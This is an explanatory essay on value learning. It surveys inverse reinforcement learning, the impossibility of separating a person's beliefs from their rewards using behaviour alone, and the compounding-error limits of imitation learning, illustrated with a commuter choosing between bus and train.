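# Learning what people want without separating their beliefs from their rewards

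## How behaviour, beliefs and rewards are related

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build systems that learn what people want, so that programmers don't have to specify it. Specifying it works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but it works badly for most everyday tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from choices. They repeat an example from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which the theory of learning by reward gives an engineer no guidance on how to score a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg.

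An alternative is to infer what people want by watching them, but this is difficult because their actions also depend on what they believe and how well they plan. Everyday psychology treats action as the joint product of belief and desire. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, argue that people understand one another by working backwards from actions to the mental states behind them. They call this inference problem ill-posed because solving it requires strong prior knowledge about what minds contain. Several designs for AI systems either skip this inference or leave its answer open.

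### The commuter

A commuter rides a 30-minute bus to work every morning although a 15-minute train runs. The commuter may like the bus, or may want only to arrive quickly and falsely believe that the railway has cancelled the train. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a commuter who likes the bus needs no help, while one with the false belief needs to hear that the train is running.

The closest published example to this case is in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). An agent walks across a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, two doughnut shops and a noodle shop, and takes a roundabout route to the café. It may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt it, or moving somewhat at random. If the noodle shop is closed, the agent may also have set out for noodles without knowing that. A liking for noodles best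 explains the route if the agent strongly believed the noodle shop was open, but if it did not believe this, the route gives no evidence about whether it likes noodles. How much an action reveals about what an agent wants therefore depends on what the agent believed when it acted.

### Policies, beliefs, rewards and planners

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation. Christiano pictures a complete human policy as a lookup table with an entry for every sequence of observations a person might make. The only entry of interest in the commuter's table is to take the bus on a working morning, and the table doesn't include the reasons for any action.

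A belief is what the agent takes to be true about the world, including what each action would lead to. Researchers usually write it as a set of probabilities. Economists often assume that these probabilities match the real chances of events, which they call rational expectations, but this assumption fails for the commuter who is wrong about the train.

A reward function, R, assigns a number to each situation and action to represent how much the agent wants it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much the agent values it. Many authors treat the two words as synonyms, and what Evans and colleagues call utility is reward in the sense used here. The two differ mostly in timing, because rewards arrive step by step. An agent with foresight cares about the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability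 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the discounted sum along one whole course of events its return. Since the return assigns a number to each entire history, every reward function defines a utility function over histories. However, Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier work, which gives examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express.

Between the reward and the policy stands the planner, p, which is whatever turns the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

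p(R) = π

which reads: planner p, given reward function R, produces policy π. Their planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness, short foresight and biases. Economists tend to list beliefs as a separate item. Putting them inside the planner has the advantage that everything standing between a wish and an action sits in one place. A planner and a reward function that together reproduce an observed policy form a decomposition of it. The commuter's policy has at least two:

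p_informed(R_bus) = π = p_misinformed(R_speed)

The left side pairs a well-informed planner with a preference for the bus, and the right side pairs a planner that has a false belief about the railway with a preference for speed. Both pairs produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this ambiguity is general, and that observing behaviour cannot resolve it without a further assumption about what counts as rational or valuable.

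### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It needs a record of what someone did, some information about how the surroundings respond to actions, and an assumption about the planner. In the basic version, the algorithm proposes a reward function, computes the policy that the assumed planner would produce from it, compares that policy with the record, and adjusts the reward function until the two match as closely as possible. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a team that used it in Google Maps to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade traffic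 and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and improved a measure of overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

What an algorithm infers about people's rewards depends heavily on the planner it assumes. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan said, and the researcher Rohin Shah agreed, that finding out what people are trying to do requires finding out how they are trying to do it. The usual assumption is that they do it nearly as well as possible. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that people are often still learning. Someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers makes poor choices for a while, and an algorithm that treats those early choices as near-optimal will misread them.

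### The noisily rational choice rule

Nobody chooses the best option every time, so most methods assume a planner that is noisily rational: it chooses better options more often. In its usual form,

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here a is one of the available actions, and P(a) is the probability that the person takes it. Q(a) is the value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive and makes the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing exp(βQ(a)) by its sum over all available actions gives the actual probabilities. The parameter β, which is zero or greater, sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues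 call β a rationality parameter, and Baker and colleagues treat it as a measure of how deterministic the agent is. Skalse and Abate call it a temperature, which is confusing because a higher temperature in physics means more disorder, while a higher β here means less.

Suppose, for illustration, that each minute of travel reduces the commuter's reward by one unit and that β is 0.1. A commuter who wants speed and knows the timetable values the bus at −30 and the train at −15. Under the rule, this gap of 15 makes the odds about 4.5 to 1 in favour of the train, so the commuter takes the bus on roughly 18 per cent of mornings. Ten bus rides in a row would have a probability of about four in a hundred million. An observer who saw those ten rides and assumed that the commuter knew the timetable would reject the hypothesis that the commuter wants speed and conclude that the commuter likes the bus.

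If the commuter falsely believes that going to the station would mean finding no train and reaching work after an hour, the bus still has a value of −30, but the train's value falls to −60 and the probability of taking the bus rises to 95 per cent. A well-informed commuter for whom the pleasure of the bus is worth 45 minutes of travel values the bus at +15 and the train at −15. The gap is again 30, so the probability is again 95 per cent. The two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible record of bus and train rides, so observing the commuter for another year would not help tell them apart.

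If researchers knew the reward independently, they could infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. After also restricting what form the beliefs could take, they used the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. Researchers can't be as sure what a person wants from a journey to work.

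The noise in the rule does not correct for an observer's mistakes about the agent's beliefs. It allows for random slips, whereas a false belief biases choices in the same direction every day. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes daily while wishing to quit. A model can predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They propose computing the value of each action from the agent's own beliefs, and inferring those beliefs together with the preferences. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error in the assumed account of how the world responds to actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. An observer makes this kind of error by valuing the commuter's options by the real timetable when the commuter uses an imaginary one.

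The noisily rational rule, the most widely used model of human choice, also does not separate mistakes from wishes. In one tradition of machine learning, its randomness stands for error, so the person meant to take the best action and sometimes failed. Economists derive the same formula without any error. They suppose that each option has, besides the value Q(a), a private bonus or penalty that varies from day to day and that only the chooser can see. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If these private amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices will look noisily rational to an observer who cannot see the amounts, with β large when the amounts are small. So when a habitual train passenger takes the bus one Tuesday, the formula fits equally well whether the passenger was absent-minded or had a heavy suitcase.

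### Designs that do not settle the split

Four kinds of design avoid committing to one decomposition of behaviour. Imitation learning uses records of what people did in different situations to learn a policy that acts as those people would. An approval-directed agent learns from an overseer's ratings of proposed actions to predict which action the overseer would rate highest after consideration. Learning from outcome judgments uses human ratings or comparisons of finished results to learn a reward model, a function that predicts those judgments and then serves as the training signal. An assistance game treats a person's actions as evidence about a reward function that the person and the machine share but only the person knows at first. The machine learns a probability distribution over the possible rewards, in some versions together with the possible planners.

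Describing all this as AI "without reward functions" or "without goals" confuses three separate claims: that the designer does not split human behaviour into beliefs and rewards, that training uses no reward signal, and that the finished system has no goals of its own. Any one of these can be true of a design while the other two are false.

Whether a designer separates people's beliefs from their rewards is a different question from whether training uses a reward signal. In learning from outcome judgments, the designer need not ask why people prefer one result to another, yet a reward signal drives the training throughout. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer deliberately splits behaviour into beliefs and rewards, but an algorithm can fit the reward function by comparing predicted choices with recorded ones, without receiving a reward signal.

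People's beliefs can affect what a system learns even if its designer doesn't try to infer them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions, whether written by people or learned by machines, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Wanting something as a means depends on beliefs about what leads to what. If the misinformed commuter were asked to score possible mornings, "on the bus by eight" might score highly only because the commuter thinks there is no train. A system trained on those scores would learn to value being on the bus.

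A system trained without rewards may still pursue goals. It can learn to imitate people from examples alone, but the people it copies have goals. If roadworks stop a commuter's bus one morning, a faithful copy of the commuter has to find another way to the office, and the only reliable method may be to reason about how to get there much as the commuter would. In an assistance game, the machine is explicitly given a goal, which is to increase a reward whose content it must learn from someone else.

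The opposite inference, that a system trained with a reward signal has reward as its goal, is no safer. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a utility function ranks outcomes, while reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, a network rewarded for picking up rubbish may come to seek rubbish, tidy rooms or something else that accompanied the reward, and need not seek the reward itself. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. If the answer depends on the algorithm, as the question supposes it might, knowing that a designer used a reward signal is not enough to determine the finished system's goals.

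## The case for inferring a reward function, and the proof that behaviour does not fix it

A record of behaviour covers only the situations that arose while someone was watching. A system that has learned that a commuter wants a short journey can plan for situations outside the record, such as a rail strike, a new tram line or a job across town. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give this as the reason to infer a reward, since engineers who knew exactly where a system would operate could have it copy the person instead.

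Armstrong and Mindermann list further advantages of inferring a reward function. It is usually much more compact than the policy it explains, and people can inspect it. A machine that plans better than the person can also pursue the same reward and outperform them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues support this last point with a 2007 result by Syed and Schapire, who found that a policy learned this way might beat the human's own. Christiano, whose objection comes later in this section, still calls the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now.

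All of these advantages depend on inferring the right reward. If the inferred reward wrongly includes a liking for the bus, a better planner will get the commuter onto the bus more reliably.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows how the environment works and knows the person's whole policy, so it would learn nothing more by watching. The observer must find the right decomposition of that policy into a planner and a reward function, where a planner is any function from reward functions to policies.

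Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The commuter might love buses, hate buses or care only about stamp collecting, and a planner that outputs bus-riding for every reward function would match the commuter's behaviour in each case.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best choices unchanged and does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. This one remains, because the person may be irrational in any environment. In terms of probability, the observer needs

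P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. To work out how well a reward explains the behaviour, the observer must already have a probability P(p) for each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Not knowing the reward would matter less if some cautious policy served the commuter tolerably under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound that they take from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the best return available under the true reward minus the return that the policy earns:

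Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Let R be the reward that allows this largest regret, and consider its negative, −R. A policy's return under −R is the negative of its return under R, so its regrets under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under R. That gap is the largest regret, so at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more.

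Suppose R gives the commuter +1 for a bus ride and −1 for a train ride, and −R gives the reverse. A system that always books the bus has no regret under R and a regret of 2 per morning under −R. Alternating between bus and train gives an average regret of 1 per morning under either reward, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret. The bound doesn't account for how probable the worst case is, so an observer who has reason to dismiss most reward functions as absurd need not worry about it, but that reason has to come from something other than the behaviour.

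### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not rule out explanations that look like cheats, such as a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann construct rival explanations that are just as simple as any sensible one, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. They write p_π for the planner that always outputs the policy π, and p_g for a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. R_π gives a reward of 1 for doing what π does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A minus sign before a planner means that it treats every reward as having the opposite sign.

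| Pair | Planner and reward | The commuter, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Wants nothing and takes the bus regardless |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy planner, reward for each action the person takes | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | Dislikes every action they take, and always picks the worst |
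| (−p, −R) | A sensible pair with both signs flipped | Wants the slowest journey, believes the train would take an hour, and perversely picks the bus |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs built from p_π and p_g degenerate. In each pair, one half carries all the information and the other is trivial.

The proof shows that the complexity of a degenerate pair is within a small constant of the minimum for any pair that fits the behaviour. Any pair that fits contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward and read off the result. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few fixed instructions, so it can't be much more complex than the policy. The flipped pair needs only two extra minus signs, which makes it about as simple as the sensible pair it came from, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish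 a person's reward from its exact opposite.

These results assume a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair has a very long name. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs, but they expect, without proof, that other bad pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion. In a note to Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah considers the argument only suggestive for the other ways machine learning favours simple models.

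Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible split is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. A sensible split has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include both figures. Judgments of what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and change when a person hears an argument, so any particular split contains information that the policy lacks. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Proving the conjecture would require a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had that definition would probably have solved the original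 problem.

A preference for simplicity does not single out the sensible pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. It favours the degenerate pairs if the conjecture is true, and the sensible pair only ties with them if it is false. In either case, the sensible pair also ties with its flipped version.

### The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 essay, Christiano reached a similar conclusion by asking what unlimited data would achieve. Suppose a researcher knows a person's complete policy, has unlimited computing power, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

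The difficulty is in modelling people's mistakes. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't identify them. A perfect model of the commuter would predict a bus ride every morning but give the machine no reason to suggest the train. Christiano doubts that brain science would solve this, because the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which nobody wants the machine to pursue.

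Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another qualifies, but designing a city or running a company does not. The exception for driving fits the success of inferred route preferences in Google Maps.

### Supplying the missing premise

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as rational or valuable that people did not learn from observation. The theorem therefore does not rule out inferring rewards from behaviour combined with such premises. Which premises to use, and how much they would help, remains an open question.

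One option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure differs, though, because she computes the odds in the first case and reads Bob's manner in the second. An observer who could see the procedure could tell which reward she had, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

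That proviso is hard to meet. In Armstrong's shorter version, a machine presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, and then it presses another. The observer knows the entire program, but the switch could still represent coercive brain surgery, release from an annoying social obligation, or a change in what the machine enjoys. Each reading implies a different reward.

Another way to supply the premise is to model known biases. Besides false beliefs, Evans and colleagues modelled hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd. An agent that discounts this way can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it walks past the doughnut shop and is tempted, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and takes a detour. The algorithm infers the strength of the bias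 along with the agent's preferences and beliefs. Given an agent that chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, whereas a version without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the same three episodes, and 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The comparison also uses human judgment as its standard, which builds in the shared premises that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) applies joint inference of rewards and biases to an assistant that gives advice, a setting close to the assistance game.

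### Learning the planner from data

Lists of biases are never complete, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through several nights and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

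They instead tried to learn the planner, as a neural network, from 8,000 simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the rewards of some tasks are known or the demonstrator is close to rational. When they assumed near-rationality, they first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

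Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred reward function. Averaged over twelve kinds of demonstrator, the version with some known rewards scored 89.5 per cent and the version that started from a rational planner scored 86.4 per cent. The same network scored 79.7 per cent when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67 per cent when trained to assume perfect rationality. Learning the planner therefore helped, but the network was a crude planner. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent for the network with some known rewards.

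When the demonstrator was rational, joint training predicted 72 per cent of actions in new grids without the rational starting point, and 64 per cent with it. But acting on the inferred rewards obtained only 2.6 per cent of the available reward without the starting point, compared with 88.5 per cent with it. The system that predicted the demonstrator best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, as the theorem and Christiano's argument would suggest.

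*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to map behaviour directly to reward, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. It needs no theory of human error, but it must be used on the same kind of behaviour it was trained on.

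Training on labelled examples also moves the normative assumption from the algorithm into the labels, because for real people someone has to decide what the true reward was. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that they used simulated people for this reason. Researchers who collected pairs of behaviour and reward from volunteers would have to infer the rewards, and if they misjudged the volunteers' biases, they could not correct the mistake from the data.

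### Structure among values

Some evidence about a person's values may come from the person's other values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people want many things as a means to others. Nobody needs to watch a stranger flee from scorpions to know that the stranger doesn't want one in the bedroom, because health and safety matter to nearly everyone. On this account the value of an outcome o is

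V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes, in the person's own view of the world, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination prevents it will value vaccination, even if it has no worth in itself. An ordinary utility function records that the person values both things and omits the link between them.

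The structure can sometimes expose a mistake. If a shopper picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies or may think the can holds tuna. Evidence that he hates anchovies makes the second explanation more likely. A system that knew how much the commuter values an extra quarter of an hour at home would similarly have reason to suspect a false belief about the train. But if it had to learn that value from more behaviour, the original ambiguity would return. De Font-Reaulx's argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. It also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless.

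### When bias is informative

Irrationality can make inference easier. A perfectly rational commuter who knows the timetable takes the train every day, whether the fifteen minutes it saves matter a lot or very little to them. A noisily rational commuter takes the bus by mistake more often when the time matters less, so how often they take the bus shows how strongly they prefer the train. Chan and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, a noisily rational person's policy identifies the reward completely, while a rational person's policy gives no information about it.

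They also simulated eight types of irrationality in random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, for at least one strength of the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward. Watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none, because planning that far ahead led to the same manoeuvre under all four rewards.

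The observer in those tests knew the bias exactly. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

### How far a slightly wrong planner corrupts the reward

No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates this question from older efforts to make the models more accurate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) answer the question using a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and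 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate found an exact condition for the noisily rational model. The inferred reward is close to the true one only if the person behaves as a noisily rational agent with a nearby reward would. This condition still holds if the observer assumes the wrong value of β, which only rescales the reward, but it fails if the assumed discount rate (the factor by which later rewards count for less) is wrong by any amount. They proved that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is then not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they call very large.

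The reason is a transformation called potential shaping. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. For an agent that discounts at γ, these additions cancel along any route except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so behaviour doesn't change. For a planner that discounts at a slightly different rate γ′, a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left at every step. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the real reward. An error about how the world responds to actions has a similar effect.

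Skalse and Abate also proved that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. This can happen, for example, when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. With β at 0.1, a commuter who prefers the bus by a tenth of a minute takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and one who prefers the train by as much takes the bus on 49.75 per cent. Mistaking one preference for the other would do the commuter very little harm, so in such cases the theorem is less worrying than the result on discounting.

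Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. They too constructed tiny biases that lead to huge errors, but they consider such biases unlikely in practice because they alter a person's choices at exactly the points in the data. They proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the planner model. Roughly, the condition means that if an action loses appeal as a parameter rises, it can't regain that appeal as the parameter rises further. They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a craft towards a landing pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed planner moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

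Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds, and that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. The experiments differ from the theorems in another way. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was one number, the position of the pad, and the observer already knew that the players wanted to land on it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward isn't excluded, but choosing which rewards to exclude requires another normative assumption.

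*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) fits the same pattern. It covers demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the task's objective, or whose actions are more random or less random than the learner assumes. The reward inferred from such a demonstrator carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own, apart from the usual error from limited data. The proof requires that some reward near the true one explain the behaviour. A commuter who wants speed but slightly misjudges its importance meets that requirement. The requirement fails if the commuter takes the bus because they wrongly believe the train is cancelled, since their behaviour then looks like a preference for the bus.

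## Imitation: copying what people do

An engineer who only needs a machine to behave as the commuter does can ignore why the commuter takes the bus. The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats copying a person as ordinary prediction. The record of the person's behaviour is a list of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the person took in it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

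Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every pair in the record. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, so if the commuter took the bus on 95 of 100 mornings, the best policy takes it with probability 0.95.

This formula contains no belief, reward or planner. The commuter who likes the bus and the misinformed one therefore produce the same clone, and training doesn't require distinguishing between them. The drawback is that a clone of the misinformed commuter will keep taking the bus.

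Cloning suits skills that people find hard to put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Language models begin by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this is a special case of behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

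### How small errors grow

The training formula measures how well a copy does only in situations that the demonstrator reached. Once the copy acts alone, its actions determine what situations come next. Suppose a copy of a human driver steers slightly too far left and drifts towards the verge. The human never went near the verge, so the record doesn't show how to steer back, and the copy's next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

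Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in a simple form. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step in situations that the demonstrator visits. The expected number of mistakes can then be as high as T²ε. If ε is instead the error rate in situations that the copy itself visits, and mistakes are easy to recover from, the figure is about Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100,

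T²ε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Tε = 100 × 0.01 = 1

A hundred mistakes in a hundred steps would mean getting everything wrong, so the first figure is a loose upper limit. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact count for one bad case, a task of predicting a sequence in which each prediction builds on the last:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

This is the count for a task where one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip happens to cancel it. With the same values, it is about 29 mistakes.

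To keep its total nearer to one mistake, the copy has to learn from the situations it gets into. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, first trains a policy on the demonstrator's record. It then lets the policy act, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the record, trains a new policy on the whole record, and repeats. After enough rounds, the record covers how to steer away from the verge. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

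The method depends on mistakes being recoverable. The full bound is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A driver near the verge can steer back in a few steps, so u is small. Nobody can undo a crash, so u can then be as large as T, which gives the T²ε bound again. The demonstrator's answers also don't correct the demonstrator's own errors. The misinformed commuter, if asked what to do outside the railway station, would still say to take the bus.

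### Continuous actions

Counting mistakes makes sense when the possible actions form a short list, such as bus or train. A steering angle can take any value, so a copy will differ from the demonstrator on almost every step, however small the differences are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures the size of the differences. It proves that in some tasks the error in use exceeds the error in training by a factor that grows like 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

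The tasks in the proof look harmless because the expert acts smoothly and predictably, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, whether the expert or nobody is in control. But the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to actions. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible systems, each with its own expert, and give the learner too little data to tell which one it faces. Each expert's way of acting steadies its own system but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would be a poor imitation of either expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually led to less error than any policy the researchers trained.

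The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's record and returns a simple policy. A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds at most a fixed kind of noise. This includes inverse reinforcement learning, so inferring the expert's reward would not avoid the problem unless the learner could also interact with the system.

More complicated policies can avoid this exponential growth in error. In the simulation, cloning did better when the policy was a diffusion model, which can represent several ways of acting, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, committing to several actions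 at a time and collecting more varied data. But if disturbances grow on their own instead of dying away, no method that learns only from recorded behavior can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

This theorem doesn't apply to language models, because text is made of discrete tokens. A language model's errors need not grow with the length of the text if the model can represent the source it is copying. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it can't, as when a limited model has to represent all the text on the internet. The gap between the trained model and the best available one can then grow in proportion to the length of the text, and no training objective that adds up errors token by token can prevent this. Other objectives could, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely.

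### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger can let its policy make mistakes because it trains in settings that can be restarted. A salesperson can't restart a relationship with a client, and a driver can't undo a crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed for settings that can't be restarted. It learns while it works and hands the decision to the demonstrator when it is unsure.

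The imitator begins with a large set of models of the demonstrator and a probability for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then keeps a shortlist of models that it takes seriously. A model is on the shortlist if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it, so a smaller α gives a longer shortlist. For each action a, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives:

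P(imitator takes a) = min π′(a), over shortlisted models π′

P(imitator asks) = 1 − Σ P(imitator takes a)

Suppose one shortlisted model of the commuter assigns probability 0.95 to the bus and 0.05 to the train, and another assigns 0.80 and 0.20. The imitator takes the bus with probability 0.80, takes the train with probability 0.05, and asks the commuter with the remaining 0.15. It never takes an action to which any shortlisted model assigns zero probability. As the models' probabilities converge, the imitator asks less often.

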